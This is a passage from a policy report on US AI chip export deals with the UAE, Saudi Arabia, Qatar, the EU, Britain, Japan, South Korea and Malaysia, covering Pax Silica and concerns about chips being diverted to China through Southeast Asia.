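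The draft would have allowed the UAE a million chips by the end of 2026. Humain's latest plan, for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, allows about 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the two Abu Dhabi buildings could run about 64,000 chips. Other Emirati sites add to the national total. In August, another Abu Dhabi company, Aleria, announced a deployment of 16,000 Nvidia chips (CairoScene, *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI*, 2026).

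In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company Humain was serving customers with AMD chips by the end of August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). It was due to start installing its 27,000 Nvidia chips in the last quarter of 2026, with large deployments from mid-2027. An unnamed American customer will use 50 of the planned 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), so most of the new capacity may serve an American business.

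### The UAE's exemption from licences

On 10 July 2026 BIS stopped requiring licences for the main buyers of advanced chips in the UAE. The exemption covers Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42. It also covers the American companies Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries. BIS published the terms in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

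Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence, including state-owned companies that BIS hasn't listed. A company can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Pentagon and the Department of Energy, which help review ordinary licence applications, have no stated role in that decision. This removes a likely source of resistance, since some Pentagon officials had doubted that G42 would fully separate from China. A former Commerce Department official told Reuters that the new system leaves no room for debate within the administration about companies such as G42 (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

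BIS also moved the UAE into a group of countries that can receive many military and dual-use goods with fewer licences. Most countries in the group are NATO members and other close allies. The UAE is the only one outside the international regimes in which supplier countries coordinate export controls. Saudi Arabia and Israel aren't in the group.

G42 and Core42 have the exemption only until 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply to BIS again. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company with mainly American owners, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, which summarised Wall Street Journal reporting. American ownership would give US authorities more power over the company's managers and accounts. But the chips would stay in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati government controls the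 electricity supply and the police.

Without licence applications to review, BIS has to rely on its export control staff in the UAE, the broader agreement with the country and the rules on forbidden end uses, which still apply. It can also remove a company from the list, but that would do little about chips the company had already installed.

### The Qatar agreement as an example

Qatar got its agreement on 23 November 2026, a year and a half after Trump's tour. The Commerce Department agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 in what it called a "Super Intelligence (SI) Partnership", using the administration's new name for AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) shows how the chips are divided between buyers, which makes it easier to follow than the Emirati draft.

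Qatar's national AI company, Qai, may receive up to 100,000 chips. Qatar set the company up in December 2025 as a subsidiary of its sovereign wealth fund. The other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The H100 equivalents in the table assume that every chip is a GB300. The electricity estimates are based on Humain's 3.1 kilowatts per chip.

| Operator | Maximum chips | H100 equivalents | Power |
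|---|---|---|---|
| Qai | 100,000 | 250,000 | 310 MW |
| American companies | 200,000 | 500,000 | 620 MW |
| Total | 300,000 | 750,000 | 930 MW |

On these assumptions, Qatar, with about three million people, would have more AI computing power than the 600,000 H100 equivalents the European Union wants from all seven of its gigafactories after expansion. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, Qai's share alone could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. It would need about 110 days to match the computing that Epoch AI estimates went into GPT-6 Astra.

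The real total could be higher because the department set the limit in chips without specifying a model. If Nvidia doubles the speed of its chips before 2028, Qai could buy twice as much computing power within the same limit. The November 2025 approvals avoided this problem by counting chips in GB300 equivalents, and the Diffusion Rule had avoided it by measuring performance.

The figure of 300,000 is also the maximum number of chips allowed, not the number ordered. To reach it, Qai would have to buy its chips and find somewhere to run them, and American companies would have to choose to build in Qatar. The terms that the department has announced don't let Qai claim any allocation those companies leave unused.

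The security conditions would then apply to daily operations. Suppose an engineering company in Doha asks to rent 5,000 chips from Qai for 90 days. That is enough for a training run of about 4 × 10^25 operations, four times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

1. Qai establishes who owns the company and who is paying. A small firm with a few employees and a very large budget would be suspicious.
2. Staff ask what the customer intends to train and whether the answer fits its business.
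3. If they accept the customer, they restrict which people can log in and from where.
4. They keep watching, because an honest customer could later pass its access on to someone else.
5. BIS monitors whether Qai meets its obligations.

If a Chinese developer were using the Doha company as a front, Qai would have to discover it through ownership records, payments and login data. The department announced requirements on physical access, remote access and customer checks but did not say what they are. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Qai must investigate a customer's owners or can accept a signed form.

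### Market share and allies

White House adviser David Sacks made the main argument for the agreements in May 2025, after meeting Sheikh Tahnoon. He wrote that China was "catching up fast" and that the country that built its "partner ecosystem" fastest would win. The reasoning is that a country's first large data centres influence what it buys later. Once engineers have written software for Nvidia chips and companies have moved their services to American clouds, switching to Huawei would be slow and expensive. The United States would also keep some influence, because the customer would depend on American suppliers for replacement chips and newer models.

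The Commerce Department also makes a commercial case, saying it expects the Qatar agreement to bring in tens of billions of dollars in chip exports and support American manufacturing. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approach as "compute diplomacy" and the November 2025 approvals as a regulatory precedent for further deals. The Gulf states are attractive customers because they have plenty of money and energy. Middle East Eye reported that commercial electricity in Saudi Arabia costs 30 to 50 per cent less than the world average.

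This case is strongest for data centres that American companies run for customers in the region, and weaker for the largest allocations to national companies. China was still too short of chips to replace Nvidia abroad, so the administration could probably have started with smaller quantities and increased them as each company showed it could meet the conditions. It partly did this with the approvals for 35,000 chips each, before the UAE's exemption removed the limit.

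### Objections to the agreements

Critics object first to moving so much computing power abroad. Reuters noted that the proposed deals could make the Gulf a third centre of AI power, after the United States and China. BIS answers that the UAE's access will not compromise data centre construction in the United States, and Emirati officials have promised matching investments there. But if TSMC cannot make enough chips for everyone, a data centre in Texas built with Emirati money would need the same scarce chips as one in Abu Dhabi.

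American operators reduce this concern but do not remove it. In a crisis, a US company can move its software and model weights out of the Gulf, but it cannot move a gigawatt of equipment. A host government could also use the company's dependence on local electricity or permits as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

Smuggling is easier to manage at these sites than in small orders. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 chips that weigh more than a tonne each, so an allocation of 35,000 chips would fill about 486 racks, which an inspector could count in a day or two. Remote use by Chinese companies is much harder to detect because every rack would still be in place. In 2025 the administration had not made clear whether it would bar Chinese developers from training models in Emirati data centres. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called for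 "verifiable guardrails" before the deal with G42 went ahead.

The secrecy of the terms makes the other objections harder to answer. The Commerce Department has described its conditions as "rigorous" since November 2025, but its announcements contain no detailed standards, inspection schedules or penalties. The Diffusion Rule's security requirements were public. Keeping floor plans and lists of security weaknesses secret is reasonable because they would help an intruder, but that doesn't explain why the public cannot know which customers the operators must refuse.

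Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued after the July rule that help in a war doesn't prove that a country can keep a data centre secure. BIS praised the UAE's export control system as a regional leader but did not publish an assessment of G42's data centres. Congress could require more, though the president's officials would still be mainly responsible for export licensing decisions. In November 2026 Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer urged Congress to pass several bills on chip controls, and Moolenaar wanted controls in the annual defence act, according to Hancock.

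### Business interests linked to the Emirati deal

In early 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon and companies connected to him had been involved in buying a stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family founded with the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's special envoy (summarised in Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The sale took place four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee put the stake at 49 per cent and the price at about half a billion dollars. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the Witkoff family at least $31 million.

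The New York Times examined a second transaction. In May 2025 Witkoff's son Zach announced that MGX, another investment firm connected to Tahnoon, would deposit $2 billion with World Liberty. According to Mediaite's *NYT Bombshell*, the White House agreed two weeks later to give the UAE access to hundreds of thousands of chips, many of them for G42. A G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, also advised World Liberty. The Times found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other, according to the passage quoted in Briefly's *NYT Bombshell*.

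The White House denies any conflict of interest. Its spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, said that Trump's assets are in a trust that his children manage, as Fortune (2026) reported. World Liberty called any connection between the investment and the chip decisions "100% false". Its spokesman, David Wachsman, said that neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff had a role in selling the stake or had been involved in the company since taking office.

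These denials answer only part of the criticism, because a trust that Trump's children manage may keep him out of daily business but doesn't stop his family from profiting. But the World Liberty investments can't explain the whole policy. The Commerce Department approved the same number of chips for Humain as for G42 on the same day, and it had military and commercial reasons for rewarding the UAE in July.

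The July rule revived the dispute because it exempted G42 from licences and promised favourable treatment for MGX's applications. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that both companies were linked to the same royal investor, and Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove suggested it could be an illegal "pay-to-play scheme". Neither has shown that officials changed a chip decision in return for money. Publishing the security assessments and the agencies' advice would make it easier to judge whether the UAE deserved its treatment on the merits.

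### The war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 improved the UAE's position in Washington. Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years, and after the fighting started they took their case directly to the White House. They cited India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a major US defence partner. BIS then named the UAE's "key role advancing U.S. interests" in the war among its reasons for the July exemption.

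The war also made the location of the data centres look more dangerous. Abu Dhabi and Doha are within range of Iranian missiles and drones, and a campus of 10 square miles cannot be hidden or moved. An attack on its power supply could stop thousands of chips. Companies can limit the damage by keeping copies of their models elsewhere, but they would need spare computing power in another country to continue a large training run or serve the same number of customers.

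The risk does not appear to have changed the main plans. In October, Ruth Berry of Nvidia said that the company's AI plans for the region "have not changed" (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Nvidia has an obvious interest in reassuring its customers, but other decisions also suggest that the plans were going ahead. Humain expanded its order that month, and Khazna was preparing the next phase of the Abu Dhabi campus in December. The Commerce Department approved Qatar's 300,000 chips nine months after the war began.

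## Technology agreements between the United States and its allies

Once BIS had abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, most American allies could buy advanced chips without a licence, so they did not need agreements like those the Gulf states signed. The Trump administration instead wanted these allies to buy more American AI, adopt security rules that keep the technology away from China, and rely less on Chinese suppliers. In the second half of 2025 it launched a programme to export complete AI systems, agreed a trade framework with the European Union, signed technology deals with the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, and founded a supply chain group called Pax Silica. None of the agreements is legally binding.

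### Exporting complete AI systems

On 23 July 2025, the day the White House published its AI Action Plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025). He told the Commerce Department to recruit groups of companies that could sell a "full-stack" package, meaning everything a foreign government or company needs to run AI. The administration reasoned that countries using American systems would also adopt American standards and depend less on technology from adversaries.

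The International Trade Administration then published the detailed rules in April 2026, in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A package must cover five layers. The "countries of concern" in the table include China and Russia.

| Layer | What it includes | Main nationality rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, networks and cloud services | Normally at least 51% US content, by value of the hardware |
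| Data | Systems for moving, preparing and labelling data | No supplier from a country of concern |
| Models | AI models and systems | Owner normally at least 51% American |
| Security | Protection for models and systems | No supplier from a country of concern |
| Applications | Software for uses such as health care, farming or defence | No supplier from a country of concern |

The hardware target may be hard to meet, since most advanced chips come from Taiwan and much of their memory from South Korea. But officials can approve a package that does not meet it.

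The rules on models allow companies from allied countries a limited role. A French developer could not normally supply a closed model, but an American company could include the French firm's open-weight model if the American company handled installation and support itself. Officials can also make an exception for a "National Champion Enterprise", a foreign company that supplies the models or most of the hardware in a package for its own country. The French firm's closed model could therefore be included in a package for France but not in one for Italy.

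Applying works like this:

1. The companies choose an American "anchor member" to submit the proposal. The largest supplier in each layer has to belong to the consortium.
2. They name at least one target country or region, the foreign competitors there, and the companies that would build and run any data centres. They don't need a buyer.
3. They list the federal help they would like.
4. The Commerce Department checks that the application is complete, then aims to decide within 60 days. It consults the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office.
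5. If the Commerce Secretary finds that the package serves the national interest, it joins a "menu" that American officials offer to foreign buyers.

A consortium on the menu can get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of its export licence applications and referrals to federal lenders, but it isn't guaranteed a licence, a loan or a customer. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* lists the agencies meant to help close deals, including the Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, and the International Development Finance Corporation, which can invest in projects and insure them against political risk. The Export-Import Bank started an initiative called ExportAI in May 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

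Consortia had submitted 78 applications when the first round closed on 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported that this was three times as many as officials had expected, and that they warned the Commerce and State departments were short of staff. The Commerce Department's timetable implied that even the last applicants would have an answer by late September, but it did not announce its first choices until 16 November.

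The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026) reports that 33 consortia, led by 19 companies that include Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, were chosen for the programme now called American SI Exports. The programme was renamed after Trump's order on terminology. The package from Salesforce's consortium offers AI agents that run on Salesforce's own cloud and use either its own models or other companies', according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

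These decisions approve sellers but not individual sales. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had urged the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft instead of endorsing deals that companies would pursue anyway. The first list gives some support to their concern, since Microsoft and IBM already sell almost everywhere and Salesforce says governments in more than 30 countries use its technology. Federal help would make more difference to a buyer choosing between an American system and a cheaper Chinese one, especially if it came with a loan. The application rules favour markets with such buyers but allow the department to approve a package for any country.

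On 30 November the department opened a second route for companies pursuing a particular foreign deal, which need to supply only the layers that the deal requires. This is more practical because a health ministry that already has a cloud provider, for example, may want only the software. It also departs from the original plan to sell the whole stack, which was meant to make customers less likely to mix American and Chinese technology.

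### The EU's chip purchases and security promise

The European Union and the United States set out their trade framework on 21 August 2025 in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), which is mostly about tariffs. The United States would charge no more than 15 per cent on most European goods, and the same limit would apply to any Section 232 tariff on semiconductors.

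A passage on energy also covers AI chips. It contains three promises:

- The EU "intends" to buy American AI chips worth $40 billion or more for use in European data centres.
- The EU "plans to work with the United States" to adopt and maintain security requirements in line with American ones, so that technology does not leak to "destinations of concern".
- Once those requirements are in place, the United States "will endeavour to facilitate" chip exports.

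The German Marshall Fund (2025) notes that the framework is not legally binding. Its wording is still firmer on other subjects than on chips. The United States "commits" to its main tariff rate, for example, while the EU only "intends" to buy chips. The energy purchases run through 2028, but the chip purchases have no deadline, and neither side specified a penalty for missing the target.

The EU by itself could not spend $40 billion on chips. Its seven planned gigafactories have a headline cost of €30 billion, or roughly $35 billion, including buildings and power equipment. If a GB300 costs a plausible $50,000 or so, including its share of the rack, $40 billion would buy 800,000 of them. They would provide as much computing power as two million H100s, more than three times what all seven gigafactories would have after expansion.

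Private companies would therefore have to buy most of the chips, and the Commission cannot order them to. It may not need to, because European companies have few alternatives to Nvidia and American cloud companies are building data centres in Europe. If purchases by American companies count, the EU could reach $40 billion without changing any policy. The joint statement doesn't specify whose purchases count or who will add them up.

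The promise on security could have more effect. An EU official called it a key term of the framework, according to Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025). It might mean checks on the customers of European data centres, limits on reselling chips, or controls on other technology that China wants, but the two sides did not choose between these. The Commission would also need national governments to cooperate, because they issue export licences in the EU.

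The EU gets little in return for now. Its members generally don't need American licences for advanced chips, so the United States has little to "facilitate". The American promise would be more useful in the future, as an argument the Commission could use against any rule that again split the EU into two groups.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and BusinessEurope welcomed the framework's implementation in their *Joint Statement* (2026), issued on 22 July. They still asked both governments to strengthen cooperation on export controls "as envisaged" in the agreement, which suggests this part was unfinished. They praised a new US-EU Technology Dialogue, which is to cover chip supply chains and AI governance, but did not mention the $40 billion.

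### Technology deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea

The United States signed Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain on 18 September 2025, Japan on 28 October and South Korea on 29 October. Each is a non-binding memorandum covering AI and other fields, such as quantum computing.

The British and American governments planned to work together on large AI infrastructure and to give researchers more access to compute, but they did not promise any number of chips. American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain at the same time. Similarly, two days after the signing in South Korea, Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the Korean government and to companies including Samsung and Hyundai. These were business decisions that the companies could have made without a memorandum.

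All three deals treat AI exports mainly as something to promote. The governments plan to help their companies sell chips, models and software together in other countries. For instance, a Korean memory maker might join an American consortium, although the US content target limits how much of the hardware it could supply. The Japanese and Korean texts also call for better protection of sensitive technology. But the memoranda create no new export controls, so Japan and South Korea still decide under their own laws what their companies may sell to China.

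The provisions on testing are more specific. CAISI, the American testing centre, and Britain's AI Security Institute are to exchange staff and work together on ways to measure what the most advanced models can do. The Japanese and Korean deals provide for similar work with those countries' AI safety institutes. The American and British institutes had already jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, so for them the British deal mostly confirmed an existing arrangement.

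The United States suspended the British deal in December 2025, within three months of agreeing to it, because American negotiators were dissatisfied with Britain's position on other subjects, including food standards and its tax on digital services. The deal was to take effect only alongside substantive progress on a wider trade agreement from May 2025. The British government had treated it as a technology partnership, but Washington also used it to seek trade concessions.

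British and American government testers continued to cooperate despite the suspension. Both teams examined the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026, and British officials worked with the American government to keep their access to new models. Joint testing is inexpensive and useful to both sides, which probably protects it from trade disputes.

In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise tariffs on South Korean cars and other goods to 25 per cent because the country's legislature had not yet approved the investment promises in its wider trade deal. The threat did not directly concern the technology memorandum, but it showed that signing one agreement with the United States would not protect a partner from pressure over another.

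### Pax Silica

The State Department started Pax Silica to reduce dependence on China across the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. Seven countries signed its declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. The Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, attended the meeting but did not sign until the following June.

| Joined | Members |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States |
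| January to May 2026 | Qatar, the UAE, India, Finland and Sweden, among others |
| June 2026 | The European Union, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama |

The initiative's founder, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, expected the June additions to bring the total to 24, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026). The article appeared in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times and drew on the Financial Times and Euronews.

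Members agree in general terms to reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers, protect sensitive technology from countries of concern and look for joint projects, but the declaration sets no quotas or deadlines. The European Commission has confirmed that it is a political statement and not legally binding. A government can join without banning any Chinese products, which helps explain why the group grew so quickly.

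The United States has since tried to give it more substance. In August 2026 the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). On 15 November ten members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, on preventing the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. The signatories were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026).

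The new declaration sets up five working groups to coordinate the protection of technology and infrastructure but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Accompanying plans include a $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) raised questions about how the United States would finance and monitor the plans. A working system in Panama could help catch smuggled chips. The fund is too small to change where the world's AI hardware comes from, since $250 million would buy only about 5,000 GB300s.

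No EU country signed the San Francisco Declaration. Three days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that European governments objected to vague definitions and possible limits on their freedom to regulate. They also disliked the word "superintelligence", which the American government now applies to all AI. A European minister who signed a text on securing superintelligence might seem to accept a claim about the technology that the Americans did not intend.

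### Security, dependence and sovereignty

In a statement from the International Trade Administration, William Kimmitt, the Commerce Department's under secretary for international trade, described the export programme as a way to deliver secure systems to "trusted partners". Few countries can build every part of an AI system themselves, and the administration would argue that the rest are safer depending on an ally than on China, which tightened its controls on rare earth exports in October 2025 during a trade dispute. The approved packages must also include cybersecurity measures and exclude Chinese suppliers from most layers, which should make hidden access by Beijing less likely.

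This is a good reason to avoid Chinese equipment in sensitive places, but it doesn't show that American supply is reliable. In June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models for customers everywhere, including in allied countries. The US government also suspended its deal with Britain, though this was less disruptive. Four days after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) required a licence for chip exports to the country because of the risk of diversion.

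The harm from a cut-off would depend on what the country has bought. A European data centre that owns its Nvidia chips could keep running them, though it might struggle to get replacements and software updates. A ministry that rents an American cloud service or a closed model could lose access overnight. The EU's planned chip purchases would therefore create less dependence than a package like Salesforce's, which runs in the supplier's cloud. Open-weight models also offer some protection, because a customer can run a saved copy on its own machines.

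The agreements do nothing to reduce the risk. The United States could have promised its partners notice before restricting a service, or an exemption for existing customers in allied countries. Either promise would have made the offer more attractive and, in an ordinary year, constrained the United States little. An administration might resist because it wants to be able to act quickly if a model turns out to be dangerous, as it did in June. Even so, it could exempt governments and hospitals from a general withdrawal.

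France made the sharpest criticism. Tao cited a Euronews report that France saw Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe" and as contrary to the EU's aim of relying less on foreign suppliers. Tao also quoted Ding Chun of Fudan University in Shanghai, who warned that Europe could be pressed to buy more American products. Chinese state media have an obvious interest in dividing the United States from its allies, but the $40 billion clause shows that the United States had already asked Europe to buy more.

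The EU still joined Pax Silica, with the Commission signing the declaration on 25 June 2026, 13 days after the letter to Anthropic. The Commission had decided that joining as a bloc was better than letting members join one by one, according to 李 in *美国据称寻求与欧盟建立AI伙伴关系*. The United States had also proposed a one-page AI partnership with the EU covering innovation-friendly regulation, joint development and export of the AI stack, and investment. Some member states feared that the United States would use the partnership to promote American products. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that EU officials had recently held talks in Washington about the restrictions on Anthropic's models.

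At the same time, the Commission was trying to make Europe less dependent. On 3 June it had proposed a package of measures on chips, cloud computing and AI, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). The two policies are compatible for now, because Europe needs American chips to build its own AI industry. The French developer Mistral, for example, used 3,800 Nvidia chips in European data centres to train a preview of its Mistral Large 4 model. The policies could conflict if the Commission favoured European suppliers in public contracts, since that would exclude some of the companies on the American menu.

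The agreements have had less success in keeping China out. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and three weeks later became a founding signatory of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The Pax Silica declaration did not prevent this. A country can also buy American chips and run Chinese open-weight models on them. The export programme bars such models from its packages, but a customer that owns the chips can download the models for free. American policy may therefore keep Huawei's hardware out of a data centre, but not DeepSeek's or Moonshot's software.

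## Malaysia's trade agreement and chips passing through Southeast Asia

Data centre companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand buy large numbers of advanced AI chips legally, and US officials suspect that Chinese companies end up using many of them. Some chips are smuggled on to China, while others stay in Southeast Asia and serve Chinese customers over the internet. In October 2025 the Trump administration got Malaysia to promise to help with export controls as part of a trade agreement, but the agreement has not taken effect. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for chips sent to the region.

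### How the chips reach Chinese users

Diversion usually involves a chain of companies. A firm in Singapore might order servers from an American manufacturer and name a Malaysian customer as the end user. Once the servers are in Malaysia, another company sells them to a buyer in China. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use servers that went to Malaysia. That November, American prosecutors accused four people of sending 400 older Nvidia A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

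The best-known estimate of how many AI chips are smuggled into China comes from a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into the country in 2024, with 140,000 as their central figure. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales. The central figure is almost three times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-group country buy in three years.

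Remote access is harder to measure because no chip crosses a border. In 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers trained their model there and could take the resulting weights home. US rules generally allowed this unless the work was for weapons or military intelligence.

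### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, shows how hard it can be to tell legal business from smuggling. It separated from a Chinese video game company in 2023 and soon became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. In October 2025 The New York Times reported that Megaspeed had bought roughly $2 billion of Nvidia technology, and that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether the company had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. The Singapore police were also investigating Megaspeed.

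Investigators had to establish who really owned Megaspeed, because a company with a Chinese parent would have needed a licence for the chips. They also had to find out whether all the chips were still in its data centres. Nvidia said it had visited several sites, found no diversion and understood that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. If Nvidia was right, Megaspeed could legally have rented every chip to customers in China.

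Nvidia has an interest in clearing a large customer, so its inspections are weaker evidence than an official audit would be. The government's work is also in dispute. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported in November 2026 that House Democrats were seeking records on the Singapore investigation to learn whether officials had mishandled it. Suspicion of Megaspeed is well documented, but no public finding shows that it broke the law.

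### Malaysia's permit rule of July 2025

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export US-made advanced AI chips from Malaysia or ship them through the country. Bloomberg had reported earlier that month that the US Commerce Department was drafting restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, so the ministry had good reason to act quickly.

These chips were not on Malaysia's own list of controlled goods. The ministry relied on a "catch-all" section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers unlisted goods when the exporter knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will misuse them. The exporter must notify the authorities at least 30 days before the shipment.

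The rule gave Malaysian officials a clearer basis in their own law for stopping a shipment that broke American rules. But it won't stop a smuggler who labels a crate of servers as something else. It also has no effect on chips that stay in Malaysia, so the engineers with the hard drives would not have needed a permit.

### The security clauses of the trade agreement

President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Unlike the memoranda with Britain, Japan and South Korea, it is meant to be legally binding, according to *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). The table shows what Malaysia promised on economic security, based on the text in The American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia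 on Reciprocal Trade* (2025).

| Article | What Malaysia must do |
|---|---|
| 5.1 | Match certain US import restrictions on other countries, or agree a timetable for doing so |
| 5.2(1) | Align with "all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and keep its companies from undermining them |
| 5.2(2) | Cooperate with a view to restricting its citizens' dealings with organisations on US blacklists |
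| 5.2(3) | Explore a system for reviewing foreign investment for security risks |
| 5.3(3) | Accept that the United States may end the agreement if Malaysia signs a new trade deal that jeopardises "essential U.S. interests" |

Article 5.1 attracted the most attention in Malaysia, but it concerns imports. If the United States put a quota on Chinese-made servers for security reasons and notified Malaysia, the Malaysian government would have to adopt a measure with equivalent effect. The text says this is to address a "shared" concern but doesn't say who decides whether a concern is shared.

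Article 5.2 is more important for AI chips. If the United States bars its companies from selling chip-testing machines to a Chinese manufacturer, a company in Penang that makes similar machines without American parts or software could normally make the sale instead, since US law may not apply to it. Malaysia would have to prevent this practice, which is called "backfill" in the agreement.

The phrase "in force" could refer to the controls of October 2025, in which case Malaysia knew what it was accepting, or to whatever controls exist at a given time. Under the second reading, Malaysia would have to follow rules that the United States had yet to write, including rules aimed at Malaysia itself.

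The other two parts of Article 5.2 are less demanding. Malaysia could satisfy the clause on foreign investment by studying a review system and deciding against it. The clause on blacklists covers BIS's Entity List and the Treasury Department's sanctions lists, but Malaysia only has to cooperate in ways consistent with its own laws.

If Malaysia signed a conflicting trade deal with another country, Article 5.3 would let the United States end its own agreement, but only after consulting Malaysia. It could then bring back the 24 per cent tariff that Trump announced for Malaysia in April 2025. The clause covers new agreements with a single country, so it probably does not apply to the upgraded trade agreement with China that Malaysia and the other members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed two days after the US deal.

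The anti-transshipment clause and the promised treaty on duty evasion are meant to stop companies from sending goods through Malaysia to avoid American tariffs, and neither deals with smuggled chips.

### What Malaysia got in return

Malaysia's main benefit was a 19 per cent tariff on most of its exports to the United States. Trump had first announced 24 per cent and then 25 per cent, according to The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*. He had lowered the rate to 19 per cent before the two leaders signed, so the agreement mostly protected a reduction Malaysia already had. The agreement also exempted some products from the tariff.

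Semiconductors were a separate and larger worry. MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), the Malaysian trade ministry's defence of the deal, puts Malaysia's 2024 semiconductor exports to the United States at 56.2 billion ringgit. That was about 28 per cent of everything Malaysia sold there. The reciprocal tariff did not apply to semiconductors, but the United States was considering a Section 232 tariff on them. An annex to the agreement states that the United States may take the agreement into account when it decides on Section 232 tariffs.

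This was much weaker than the EU's 15 per cent limit on any semiconductor tariff. The Malaysian agreement is similarly vague about American export controls. If the United States decides that Malaysia is cooperating on security, it "may take such cooperation into account" when applying those controls.

Malaysia also agreed to facilitate, as far as practicable, about $70 billion of investment in the United States over ten years. The trade ministry says private companies would make these investments for commercial reasons.

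### The argument over sovereignty

Critics in Malaysia called the agreement an "act of surrender", partly because Article 5.1 requires Malaysia to copy American measures but places no matching duty on the United States. They also feared for Malaysia's neutrality. China is one of the country's largest trading partners, and a duty to follow American restrictions could force Malaysia to act against Chinese companies it has no dispute with.

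Tengku Zafrul Aziz, the trade minister who negotiated the deal, told parliament that dealing with the world's largest economy was a "geopolitical reality" for a trading nation. His ministry gave a more detailed defence:

- Malaysia need only act when its own interests are also at stake, after discussions with the United States.
- Any new restriction would go through Malaysian law.
- The United States gets no veto over Malaysia's trade deals with other countries.
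- Without an agreement, Malaysian goods could face tariffs of 24 per cent or more, which would threaten jobs in electronics and other industries.

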